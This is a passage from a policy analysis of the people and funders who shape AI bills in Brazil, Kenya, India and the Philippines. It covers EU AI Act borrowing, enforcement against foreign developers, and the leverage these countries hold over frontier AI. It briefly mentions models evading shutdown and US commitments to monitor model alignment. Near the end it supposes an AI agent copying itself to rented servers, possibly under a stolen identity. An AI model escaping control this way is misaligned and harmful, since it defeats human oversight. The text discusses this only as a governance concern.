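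Some differences were tiny. Twenty-three people answered a question about which part of government the regulator should belong to. According to UP-CIDS, 39% chose the information technology department and 35% the science department, which works out at nine votes to eight. Florano and colleagues write in their recommendations that more participants favoured the science department, but that was true of the separate question about funding, not of this one.

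The brief does not name an outside funder for the forum. The university is public, and its researchers had no obvious reason to avoid asking about catastrophic risk. Their questions may therefore have simply followed the draft, since people who analyse a bill clause by clause tend to ask about what is in it.

#### The Commission on Human Rights

The Commission on Human Rights, an independent body under the Philippine constitution, also advised Congress. Its *Position Paper on House Bills* recommends combining the AI bills into one "mother bill" and requiring developers or users to assess an AI system's effects on human rights beforehand and keep correcting bias. The Commission also wants an independent oversight body and legal protection for marginalized groups.

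This advice fits the Commission's mandate. The working group has adopted a similar approach, with one bill and a list of rights, but others wanted these too, so it is hard to tell how much the Commission influenced the outcome.

### AI Safety Diliman and its funders

AI Safety Diliman is a new organisation at the University of the Philippines' main campus that trains people early in their careers for AI safety research or policy. Its funding comes from a part of the AI safety movement that is especially worried about catastrophe, so it is a good test of whether funders determine which risks their recipients discuss.

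Its supporter, Kairos, is a nonprofit that helps people enter the field of AI safety. Kairos (2026) says its staff care deeply about the risks from advanced AI, and announced a grant of 50 million US dollars over two years from Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy explained, while it still had that name, that its global catastrophic risks team was handing the funding of most university AI safety groups over to Kairos.

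The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports work to reduce catastrophic risks, is AI Safety Diliman's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is usually an established charity that receives and manages money for a smaller group. The amount AI Safety Diliman receives is not public. The 50 million dollars cover all of Kairos's work, most of which is unrelated to the Philippines.

#### What its fellows work on

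Despite these funders, AI Safety Diliman mostly presents AI safety as a problem of imported software. In the announcement for its *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, the group lists current harms such as biased hiring algorithms, election deepfakes and content moderation that misses Philippine context. It also says that most AI safety work concentrates on the companies that build frontier models, and that too few people study how countries should govern the systems they import.

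In May 2026, fellows from its first training programme presented projects with a similar emphasis. AI Safety Diliman's *AI Governance Accelerator Project Demo Day* lists work on schools, the courts and call-centre employees. In one project, researchers examined how language models answer questions about Vice President Duterte's impeachment.

Another project came closer to the funders' concerns. According to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026), it explored how countries that mostly consume frontier AI could protect themselves from "systemic and cross-border AI risks". That phrase could cover both a catastrophe and a failure at a foreign cloud company that closes Philippine banks for a day.

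#### Yanro Ferrer

One fellow, Yanro Ferrer, has a more direct connection to Congress. He drafts bills and does legislative research for a House member, whom his published biography does not name. He also teaches at Ateneo de Manila University. He and another fellow, the lawyer Edsel Tupaz, wrote the Inquirer opinion piece that urges Congress to regulate how Philippine organisations deploy AI instead of concentrating on frontier models.

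If funders dictated which risks their fellows stressed, one would expect the opposite argument. The two men's supervisors also came from the AI safety field: Dagohoy, Lexley Villasis of AI Safety Diliman, and Ze Shen Chin, who works on AI standards and is affiliated with a research group at Oxford.

Ferrer and Tupaz do not rule out catastrophic risk. They suggest that legislators use international databases, including one of reported AI incidents, to choose which risks to regulate, and they say these databases cover both catastrophic risks and harmless ones. But a record of past incidents has the same limitation as India's proposed database.

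Kairos may not mind what the fellows write about. It counts the people who go on to full-time jobs in AI safety, about 80 so far across its programmes, and does not present the wording of bills as a measure of its success. A fellow who studies call centres in 2026 might work on loss of control over AI in 2028. The Philippine case is therefore good evidence that this money did not buy a particular argument, but weaker evidence that it won't influence which dangers Filipino experts take seriously.

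Discussion of extinction had also reached Manila before AI Safety Diliman's first fellows finished their projects. In October 2024 AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit, planned an online roundtable on whether AI safety should focus on existential risks or a wider range of risks. A government science institute supported the event, according to DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable* (2024). Cayetano and Salceda introduced their bills about eight months later, but the announcement doesn't connect either legislator to the roundtable.

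### Kenya's advisory committee

Kenya's bill would create a permanent committee to advise the AI Commissioner on trends, risks, rules and retraining. The Parliament of Kenya lists its members:

- the Commissioner, as chair
- one representative each of the ICT ministry, the data protection office and the national science commission
- two experts in AI ethics and human rights, whom the minister would appoint on the Commissioner's recommendation
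- two people "of each gender" whom the Council of Governors, which represents the counties, would nominate
- one person from civil society with expertise in technology or human rights

There would be nine members if the counties send one man and one woman, or eleven if they send two of each. No seat requires expertise in technical AI safety, such as testing whether a model evades shutdown. The science commission could send an engineer with that expertise, and the Commissioner could hire such an engineer, but the bill would guarantee only the two experts in ethics and human rights.

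Workers have no seat either, although the committee would advise on retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. Job loss is one of the bill's main concerns, so it is harder to argue that committee seats simply match the harms a bill names. Companies have no seat of their own, which might worry the senators who think the bill neglects local developers.

The committee would also have limited independence, because the Commissioner it advises would chair it and recommend two of its members. It would have to meet only four times a year.

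Parliament would fund the Commissioner's office, but the office could also accept grants, gifts, donations and endowments. A foundation worried about catastrophe could pay for tests of frontier models, or a technology company could pay for training. The digest describes audits and annual reports for the office but mentions no ban on gifts from companies the office regulates.

The digest does not identify anyone outside Parliament who helped Senator Nyamu write the bill, so the seats show only whose advice she wants a future Commissioner to have.

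### India's drafting committee

The committee that drafted India's guidelines, led by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, consisted of academics, officials and people from the private sector. Its members included Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India and Rahul Matthan, a partner in the law firm Trilegal. Another member, Sharad Sharma, co-founded iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry. Debjani Ghosh, of the government think tank NITI Aayog, used to run Nasscom, the industry's main association.

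The committee also included Abhishek Singh, who then headed the government's programme for subsidised chips. Singh's job was to spread AI, which probably helps explain why he and people from the software industry agreed on "innovation over restraint". None of these members represented workers, and the guidelines do not list job losses among their main risks.

But these members also accepted loss of control as one of those risks. Ravindran's technical background may have helped, though the guidelines do not record who proposed including it. Microsoft sells access to frontier AI and had a researcher on the committee, yet loss of control stayed in the guidelines. The company might have objected more strongly if the guidelines had been binding.

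### Training and models for many parliaments

Legislators also learn from international organisations, which can spread the same list of dangers to many countries. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published a guide for members of parliament in 2026. In *Governing AI*, Gutiérrez (2026), a professor at the University of Los Andes in Colombia, describes nine ways to regulate AI, from voluntary principles to fines and criminal liability.

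An official of the Inter-Parliamentary Union commented on the guide, and some of its ideas came from the Union's meetings. UNESCO also held a public consultation on a draft in 2024 and received more than 100 submissions, including some from Brazil, Kenya, the Philippines and India.

The guide's recommendations list discrimination, sexual deepfakes, political misinformation, mass surveillance and unequal access to AI as problems for legislators to consider, but not catastrophe or loss of control. A legislator who relied on the guide would have a good introduction to most of the harms in the Brazilian and Kenyan bills, but would need another source for Cayetano's warning.

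The guide's final version appeared too late to have caused those bills to omit catastrophe. National drafts also influence the guide, since Gutiérrez uses Brazil's bill and an earlier Philippine one as examples, which makes them models for other parliaments. But he advises against copying foreign rules without the institutions to support them, and against writing laws with the help of "experts" alone.

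Conferences are another source of ideas. Kenya's Senate adopted a report on a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 about the role of parliaments in responsible AI, according to Mzalendo's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence (AI) Conference* (2026). The Senate published Nyamu's bill less than three months after the conference, but the timing alone doesn't show a connection, because a long bill may have been in preparation well before then. Mzalendo's entry does not list the conference's speakers or funders.

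In February 2026 the Philippine House organized an AI training course for ASEAN parliaments, where Speaker Dy gave his warning about terrorism. Lalu reports that Dy also promoted a Philippine bill against fake news, which the government and congressional leaders had made a priority. The host of a training course can thus recommend its own concerns to neighbouring countries. Cayetano and Salceda's bills were already before the same Congress, but Lalu's account of the speech does not mention loss of control.

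### Lobbying as expertise

Lobbyists often know things that legislators need to know. A bank can explain how long a human review of a loan takes, and a model's developer can explain which tests are possible. But a company that would have to pay for a test has a reason to exaggerate how hard it is, and a legislator without independent advice may not notice.

In Brazil, lobbying affected the bill's timing and probably its contents. Brasil de Fato reported in 2024 that the Senate committee had failed to vote on Gomes's report because of lobbying by technology companies and CNI, as well as resistance from the right. Gomes later removed the provisions on mass layoffs at CNI's request. This is the clearest case in the four countries of outside advisers changing which harms a bill addresses. The removed provisions addressed a present harm, so lobbying does not work only against clauses on distant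 catastrophes.

Supporters of regulation lobby as well. In its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), Data Privacy Brasil urged senators to back Gomes's compromise and warned of pressure from powerful industries, although it regretted the weaker protection for workers. Its co-director, Bioni, had helped write the original draft, so the group was partly defending his work. In the Philippines, Danielle Castillo, one of AI Safety Diliman's speakers, has helped lobby Congress on AI governance.

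Some public bodies gave the same advice as industry. Brazil's federal audit court warned that excessive or premature regulation could hold back innovation. Senators who weakened a duty may have been listening to the court as well as to CNI, the national industry confederation.

### Do funders and professions decide which risks a law names?

The evidence that drafters' professions influence how they frame AI risk is strongest in Brazil. Eighteen jurists produced a bill about rights, explanations and appeals, which lawyers know how to write into law. Even the bill's later definition of systemic risk refers to fundamental rights. In India, a committee led by a computer scientist listed loss of control as a risk, perhaps because computer scientists are more likely than lawyers to have thought about a system that ignores its operator.

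Senator Pontes, who trained as an aeronautical engineer and became Brazil's first astronaut, also fits this pattern. He proposed replacing the jurists' text with his own, which had a one-article chapter on principles to protect "the human species" and personal data. Gomes's summary does not explain what would threaten the species. Pontes may have been thinking of extinction, or of human dignity in general.

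An adviser's profession may predict the style of a remedy better than it predicts which dangers the adviser will mention. Although Cayetano is a lawyer, she gave the most explicit warning about superintelligence of any sponsor in the four countries. Ravindran's committee had technical expertise but recommended no tests designed for loss of control.

If governments pick advisers who already share their priorities, a bill may match its advisers' professions even when the advisers have changed nobody's mind. Brazil's Senate chose jurists because it wanted a legal text, and India's ministry chose people who were likely to support its AI programme.

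The claim about funders has less support. AI Safety Diliman received money from people worried about catastrophe, but two of its fellows argued for putting deployment first. One organisation is too little evidence to decide the question, especially since its fellows only recently began to publish. Industry's influence is better documented, but CNI used its political weight to change a bill without needing to fund the people who wrote it.

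Published accounts of the two Philippine bills do not identify anyone who advised Cayetano on superintelligence or helped Salceda write his ban on systems that nobody can stop. The case that funders have influence would be much stronger if a foreign-funded safety group did so. It would be weaker if the legislators' own staff found the ideas in the news, which would also mean that a little reading did more than any advisory body in Manila to get the risk of losing control of AI into a bill.

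## Whether a law modelled on Europe's fits countries that build no frontier AI

Many drafters of AI bills in the Global South have borrowed from the EU's AI Act. The EU has some large AI developers of its own, such as France's Mistral, and its market is so big that American companies can hardly ignore its rules. Kenya and the Philippines have neither advantage, and critics in both countries doubt that a similar law would work there.

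### How European rules spread

Data protection law is the best-known precedent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Brazil passed a similar law that year, and Kenya passed one in 2019. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on other countries' laws the Brussels effect.

Companies sometimes extend European rules to other countries voluntarily. Once a company has rebuilt its software for Europe, running that version everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining two. Microsoft said in 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide. But Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which took them out of the GDPR's reach. Voluntary extension may therefore leave out the Global South.

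Trade gives governments a reason to copy Europe's rules. Companies can most easily send personal data from the EU to countries whose data protection the European Commission considers adequate, and Kenya opened talks about an adequacy decision in 2024. The AI Act has no similar list of approved countries, but it does apply to foreign companies that put AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley notes. It can also apply when people in the EU use an AI system's output, so a Manila outsourcing firm that ranks job applicants for a German client might have to comply whatever the Philippine Congress does.

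Copying also saves drafters work, because the AI Act offers ready-made definitions, risk tiers and penalties. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Antigua and Barbuda was studying the Act, intending to adopt similar rules. The institute warns against copying and pasting, because countries that make AI and countries that only use it have different interests.

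The effects of the EU's AI rules will probably spread unevenly to other countries. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test it runs to satisfy the EU also helps Kenyans. But a rule that makes a bank explain why it refused a customer in Lyon does nothing for a customer in Nairobi. Developers can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with Llama models that could interpret images.

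### The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold

The AI Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, which are simple calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A leading AI chip of 2023 could do at most about a thousand trillion operations per second, so it would have needed more than 300 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips could reach it in about 12 days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice.

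The threshold is a rough substitute for measuring what a model can do. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

The research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the threshold by about mid-2025. Most came from American and Chinese companies, though Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco had also built some. None came from Brazil, Kenya, India or the Philippines. One of the 33, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's data up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China still account for nearly all the computation behind frontier models.

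The threshold is also going out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can change it without a new act of the European Parliament. If the Philippine Congress wrote the same number into a statute and gave no agency the power to update it, only Congress could change it.

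### Ferrer and Tupaz's argument

Yanro Ferrer and Edsel Tupaz argued against copying the EU's AI law in a June 2026 Inquirer opinion piece. They wrote that most AI bills in the Philippine House follow the EU's structure, including risk tiers, assessments before release and duties for models whose training compute exceeds a threshold such as 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. These bills put most of the burden on providers.

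Critics of adopting EU-style AI rules in the Philippines think the EU can make such rules work because it has developers to regulate, institutions to supervise them and a market that foreign companies want. The Philippines has no frontier developer and may be unable to enforce its law against one abroad. In their view, duties on frontier developers would then have little practical effect, while Congress would neglect the Filipino companies that use AI.

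Ferrer and Tupaz would instead base a company's duties on the function it is performing at the time. Congress would identify a harmful or risky activity, choose a control for it, and then decide who must apply that control.

#### The lending platform

Their example is a Philippine lending platform that develops its own credit-scoring model. It supplies the model to partner banks and also uses it to assess its own borrowers. Ferrer and Tupaz call the platform a provider, deployer and user at once, and argue that the pending bills have no clear place for it. Under their alternative, its duties would change at each step:

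| What the platform does | Its duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a borrower | Disclosure | It tells Ana, now applying in Manila, that software is assessing her |
| Supplies the model to a bank | Audit | An auditor checks whether the model treats similar applicants differently |
| Refuses a loan | Explanation | It tells Ana which facts counted against her |

If a partner bank used the model to refuse Ana, the bank would owe her the explanation, but the platform would still be responsible for the audit. Ferrer and Tupaz do not say who would carry out the audit or what would happen if the model failed.

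The AI Act handles this example better than Ferrer and Tupaz suggest. A company that is both a provider and a deployer has both sets of duties. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer also takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. Ferrer and Tupaz acknowledge that the AI Act has rules for such changes of role and complain that the Philippine bills omit them. If that omission is the problem, the Philippine Congress could solve it by copying more of the AI Act.

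The example becomes more difficult if the developer is in Shanghai. Blocking a website would not help Ana, because a company registered in the Philippines makes the decision. A duty to explain refusals does help her, since it binds the local lender no matter who wrote the software. The audit is harder to enforce against a supplier abroad, but Congress could forbid lenders to use unaudited models. The Shanghai company would then have a reason to cooperate if it wanted Philippine customers.

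Ferrer and Tupaz's plan to put the central bank in charge of AI in lending would cover the partner banks in the example but not the platform, because the Philippine Securities and Exchange Commission regulates online lenders that are not banks. The two regulators would have to agree on what counts as an adequate audit.

Some of this work does not need a new law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the National Privacy Commission already applies the Data Privacy Act to AI systems that process personal data, including during training. Ferrer and Tupaz suggested that an executive order could start coordination between agencies, and the council that President Marcos created five months later could do this.

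### How much Philippine drafters have copied

Two weeks after the opinion piece appeared, Representative Benitez gave a different account of the substitute bill, saying his team had compared international frameworks but had not copied them, The Manila Times reported. Bayoran, in *Benitez pushes balanced AI regulation*, adds that Benitez invited regulators, business leaders and technology experts to challenge the bill's provisions.

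The draft's four risk tiers and conformity assessments closely resemble the EU's. But according to Florano and colleagues, it also builds on existing Philippine research institutions and creates an advisory council of 17 government agencies. The new commission would have to consult each sector's regulators when it writes rules, which partly answers Ferrer and Tupaz's complaint that Congress ignores the regulators' expertise. Published accounts of the draft mention no computing threshold.

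Ferrer and Tupaz give no count to support their claim about most House bills. Representative Brian Poe's bill fits their description well. The Inquirer's *Brian Poe introduces innovative AI governance bill* (2025) reports that the bill's four risk levels draw on European frameworks and that providers of general-purpose AI would have to document their models and be open about their training data. House Bill 57 fits less well, because computing power is not among its criteria for high-risk systems, as reproduced by Policy Observatory.

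Other bills seem to follow an American model. In a later article, *From principles to practice*, Ferrer and Tupaz (2026) discuss House Bills 2827 and 3195, which list five rights, including privacy and freedom from algorithmic discrimination. The list closely resembles the White House's non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Ferrer and Tupaz describe such bills as "rich in rights but poor in mechanisms", which is nearly the opposite of importing too many of Europe's regulatory mechanisms.

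They also write that the council in several bills could only give advice. That description leaves out a separate board in House Bill 13, which would regulate AI deployment, according to the explanatory note by Romualdez and colleagues.

### The case for borrowing

Foreign developers may find European rules easier to accept because they already follow those rules. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed a code of practice, under which they assess and reduce systemic risks. A Philippine regulator that asked for the documents they already prepare under the code would add little to their costs. If the regulator designed its own test instead, a developer might choose not to serve the Philippine market.

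This argument is strongest for documents and test results that already exist. The Philippine regulator would still need staff who could understand them and a legal right to see them, because companies do not publish everything they send to Brussels. Even the EU has few such staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

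A second argument for borrowing from Europe's law is that a country should have powers over frontier models before it needs them. A threshold would cost Philippine companies little, since none of them builds frontier models and none would have to comply yet. Other countries could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations fairly soon. India's 38,000 subsidised chips could probably do it in a week or two if they were all top-end and worked together on one training run, although many users share them.

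A threshold that India might soon cross would no longer identify the world's most capable models. Legislators who want early powers over frontier models would do better to let a regulator update the threshold, or to combine it with tests of what a model can do. They could also put these powers in a short clause and devote most of the bill to deployers. Congress could follow Ferrer and Tupaz's priorities and still cover frontier models.

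### The similar criticism in Kenya

Kenya's bill borrows heavily from the AI Act, according to TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers*. The article says the bill would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring by government, both close to European prohibitions, though Parliament's digest lists no specific banned practices. It also describes critics who, like the Senate committee, worry about the cost to startups, and warns that companies could face several overlapping regulators.

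In *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, Gichana (2026) objects that the bill is too prescriptive for such a young industry. She argues that the Central Bank of Kenya can already supervise new technology in banking, so an AI Commissioner might duplicate its work. She prefers the more flexible approaches of the United States and Britain, and cites the Nation Media Group's own AI policy as a sign that Kenyan companies are starting to regulate themselves.

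Gichana shares Ferrer and Tupaz's respect for existing regulators, but she worries that companies using AI in finance or telecommunications will face too many duties, while they worry about too few. The complaint about the computing threshold is also specific to the Philippines, since published summaries of Kenya's bill mention no such threshold. The Kenyan bill's high-risk duties would apply mainly to uses that Kenya already has, such as credit scoring.

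Her objection to imported models also applies to her own foreign examples. The United States has OpenAI and Anthropic, as she points out, so a Kenyan law based on American policy would also be modelled on a country with very different interests. And the Nation Media Group's policy covers only its own staff and products, so it would not help a Kenyan whose bank used a faulty credit score.

### Europe's delays and amendments

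Countries that copied the EU's AI Act did so before the EU had finished putting it into practice. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the resulting regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Some duties for AI built into regulated products will start only in August 2028.

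A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. A standard turns a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into steps a company can follow and an auditor can check. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). They published their first standard under the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026.

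The amendments also banned AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect this December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Regulators may now limit some high-risk duties for products where other safety laws give equal protection. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the basic risk-tier approach as unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to keeping that approach. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only delayed the problem.

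Countries that model their AI laws on Europe's could now have to apply them before Europe applies its own. Vietnam's law gives some existing bank systems until September 2027 to comply, three months before the EU's duties for credit scoring begin. Vietnamese regulators may therefore have to decide what a good assessment looks like before European regulators have any experience to share. In the Philippines, the substitute bill would protect companies that follow recognized standards, but almost no European standards are ready for them to use.

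A legislature can also copy an outdated version of the European law. A bill that took its list of prohibitions from the 2024 Act would lack the new ban on sexual images, even though deepfakes are among Filipino legislators' main concerns. The substitute bill avoids this particular problem because it prohibits AI-generated abuse imagery.

The delays did not affect the EU's main duties for frontier developers. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises frontier models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The office can demand access to a model, fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the EU market, though it prefers to start with technical discussions.

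The European rules now in force for frontier models are therefore the ones Ferrer and Tupaz consider least suitable for the Philippines. The duties that would help Ana take effect in a year. Philippine legislators can either wait to see how those duties work for loans in Europe or introduce their own first.

### Enforcing a law against a foreign developer

A country can easily claim authority over foreign AI, but collecting fines from foreign companies is harder. House Bill 57 covers imported systems and foreign online platforms that affect Filipinos, and TechCabal reports that Angola wants its law to apply to any system that affects its citizens, wherever the developer is. But if a California company has no office or bank account in the Philippines, the regulator there has nothing to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

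The regulator could still block the service or forbid local companies from buying it. In January 2026 the Philippines, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexual images of real people. The Philippines lifted its block within about a week, after xAI promised to remove the tools responsible. The government did not need a European-style AI law to impose the block. But blocking cuts off everyone who uses the service harmlessly, and a developer can still supply its model through other companies.

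Data protection authorities have had some success too. When Brazil's ANPD ordered Meta in 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, the company suspended some AI features in the country. The ANPD allowed training to resume about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier to object. Kenyan courts used existing laws to halt the iris-scanning project Worldcoin, according to TechCabal.

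Nigeria's competition and consumer regulator fined Meta 220 million dollars in July 2024 for taking Nigerians' data without authorization, the Tony Blair Institute reports. A tribunal upheld the fine in 2025, and Meta warned it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. In an earlier dispute, India's IT ministry told technology companies to seek approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped the requirement after the industry objected.

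These cases make Ferrer and Tupaz look too pessimistic about enforcement in general. Their doubts about frontier rules have more support. The successful orders concerned local people's data, bodies or images, so a regulator could describe the harm and check fairly easily whether it had stopped. None required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or change how it trained a model used worldwide.

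The best test of whether a copied frontier rule can work would be a regulator's order to a foreign developer. Brazil's ANPD, for instance, might one day use Bill 2338 to demand an American developer's records of tests for systemic risk. If the developer handed them over and fixed a problem that ANPD found, the rule would have had a practical effect. If the developer refused and kept selling to Brazilian companies without consequences, Ferrer and Tupaz would be right about frontier rules even in a much larger market than their own.

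Vietnam may provide evidence on ordinary uses sooner. By late 2027 it should be clear whether foreign suppliers of credit-scoring software have submitted to Vietnamese assessments, stopped selling to the country's banks, or left the banks to do the paperwork. If many suppliers comply and correct faults that the assessments find, a European-style law can help borrowers in a country without frontier developers. If the banks only file forms, Ferrer and Tupaz will have a good case for starting with the lender's duties to people like Ana.

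## How far these bodies can influence frontier AI

A law on credit scoring can work even if the model comes from abroad, because local lenders have to obey the law. Frontier AI development is harder to influence because American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most capable models. Nvidia designs most of the chips in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML. The Science Academies Forum of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India and China, complains in its joint statement (2026) that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms".

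### The commitments made in Washington

Frontier developers made their newest safety commitments to the White House. On 3 December 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines under a September accord. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists the main ones. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies should also announce by then how they will monitor their models' alignment and keep them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

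These promises address loss of control more directly than Kenya's or Brazil's bill, but the reported meeting included no foreign government. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force. A Kenyan senator who thought an auditor too lenient would have no formal way to object.

American legislators have little control over the accord either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that it is nonbinding. Congress did not have to vote on it. The sceptical case is therefore partly about legislatures in general. People in Nairobi may still benefit if an auditor finds a dangerous fault, but their government will have had no part in the audit.

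### The argument that bystanders matter

Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan argued in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) that some countries in the Global South could affect whether highly capable AI causes a catastrophe. The paper describes four ways this could happen. A company might train a dangerous model in one of these countries, or depend on workers there to train it. Local developers might make an open model more dangerous, and governments could strengthen or weaken international rules.

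Much of the argument is about keeping these countries from becoming weak points. If a company trained a dangerous model in India, Indian law would apply to it directly. But to change a model that an American company trains in Iowa, India would need to have something the company wants and be willing to withhold it. The three researchers examine this kind of bargaining less closely, and they do not treat consumer markets or minerals as separate sources of leverage.

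They also rely heavily on India and Singapore. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, and India has a far larger technology industry than Kenya or the Philippines. Evidence about these two may not apply to the rest.

Legislatures have some say over most of the possible levers:

| Lever | Important holders | What a legislature can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre sites and power | India, Malaysia, Brazil | Attach conditions to tax breaks and permits |
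| Data and annotation labour | Kenya, India, the Philippines | Regulate data use, wages and working conditions |
| Talent | India | Fund research and training |
| Access to markets | India, Brazil, Indonesia | Make safety duties a condition of sale, though the executive or a court usually orders a block |
| Minerals and chip assembly | Congo, Indonesia, Chile, Malaysia | Restrict exports by law, though ministers usually set quotas and permits |
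| International votes | Every government | Approve or reject treaties in many countries, while the executive negotiates and votes |

### Sites and power for data centres

Abungu, Malonza and Adan pointed out that India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. AIRAWAT, the fastest for AI, ranked 75th in the world in 2023. They also expected foreign companies to rent space in colocation centres, where several tenants share a building, power and cooling. A chatbot benefits from servers near its users, but training can happen far away. Many poorer countries could offer cheap land, good fibre connections and tax breaks.

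The researchers proposed two sets of rules. Developers who wanted to use a public supercomputer would have to report large training runs, and pause them if a model showed both significant capabilities and signs of misalignment. Private operators would have to monitor and report large runs and perhaps check who their customers were. For colocation centres, governments could add random inspections and high penalties for failing to report.

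Investment has grown since then. Google announced a gigawatt-scale AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam in October 2025. After the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said the infrastructure commitments made there exceeded $250 billion, according to NewsX. Such facilities often take years to build, and some will run existing models instead of training new ones.

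Frontier training sites have also grown. The 2023 paper took 10 megawatts as the minimum for a data centre that could host an AI supercomputer, and the largest clusters now draw hundreds of megawatts. A one-gigawatt site running all year would use well over half as much electricity as Kenya generates. Kenya is therefore unlikely to host the largest training runs soon, whatever its Senate decides.

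The paper's assumption that the United States was unlikely to deny India the most powerful chips also looks less safe, because the Biden administration's short-lived export rule would have capped India's supply. India could hardly threaten to close its data centres to American companies while it needed American permission to buy the chips for them.

So far, governments have used data-centre policy mainly to attract investment. India's budget of February 2026 proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Brazil's Redata tax breaks came with conditions, including using renewable energy and reserving a share of capacity for the Brazilian market. A legislature could also make such tax breaks conditional on reporting large training runs, which would not require a new kind of law.

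The main cost would be lost investment, because a company that disliked the condition could build in another country. The loss would probably be small if the condition only required a report, and larger if inspectors could stop a training run that had already cost millions of dollars. India could ask for more than most countries, since companies also want to be close to its customers and engineers.

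Customer checks by data centres might help even if nobody trains a frontier model in India. An AI agent that copied itself to rented servers would need someone to supply an account and payment. A data centre that knew its customers would be more likely to notice the agent, though a capable one might use a stolen identity.

### Data and annotation labour

The 2023 argument about workers concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. The researchers report that Sama paid data labellers in Kenya about $13 to $16 a day. They propose higher minimum wages, compulsory psychological support and higher taxes on the contractors, partly to make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

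A developer that used 1,000 labellers at 16 dollars a day for 250 days would pay them four million dollars in total. Doubling their pay would cost another four million, which would make a great difference to the workers but not much to a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on computing for one model. Abungu and her co-authors acknowledge that the largest companies might be able to afford this.

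The measure could also backfire. Human feedback is one of the main ways to make a model refuse harmful requests, so a developer that bought less of it might spend less on safety and keep the same raw capabilities. The argument depends on companies not wanting to release a severely misaligned model. But even a careful company might not notice the misalignment, and competitors might pressure it to release early.

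Legislatures' influence over AI developers through data work has weakened since 2023, as the researchers thought it might. Developers now use AI models to judge many answers, and they train models on mathematics and programming problems that software can check. For difficult subjects they often hire specialists, many of them in rich countries. Companies can also leave a country. Scale AI's platform Remotasks stopped offering work in Kenya in March 2024, with little warning to workers who depended on it.

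Kenyan politicians have also feared losing this business. A 2024 Senate bill would have made local outsourcing companies, instead of their foreign clients, responsible for workers' claims. Better pay and psychiatric care are well justified for the workers' own sake, but labour law is a poor way to slow down frontier AI.

Control over data gives governments somewhat more influence, as Brazil's 2024 order against Meta showed. Brazil's AI bill would make developers pay for protected works, and an Indian government committee proposed compulsory royalties in December 2025. None of these measures concerns catastrophic risk. A company can also leave one country's data out of training, which might make its model worse in local languages without making it safer.

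### Talent and open models

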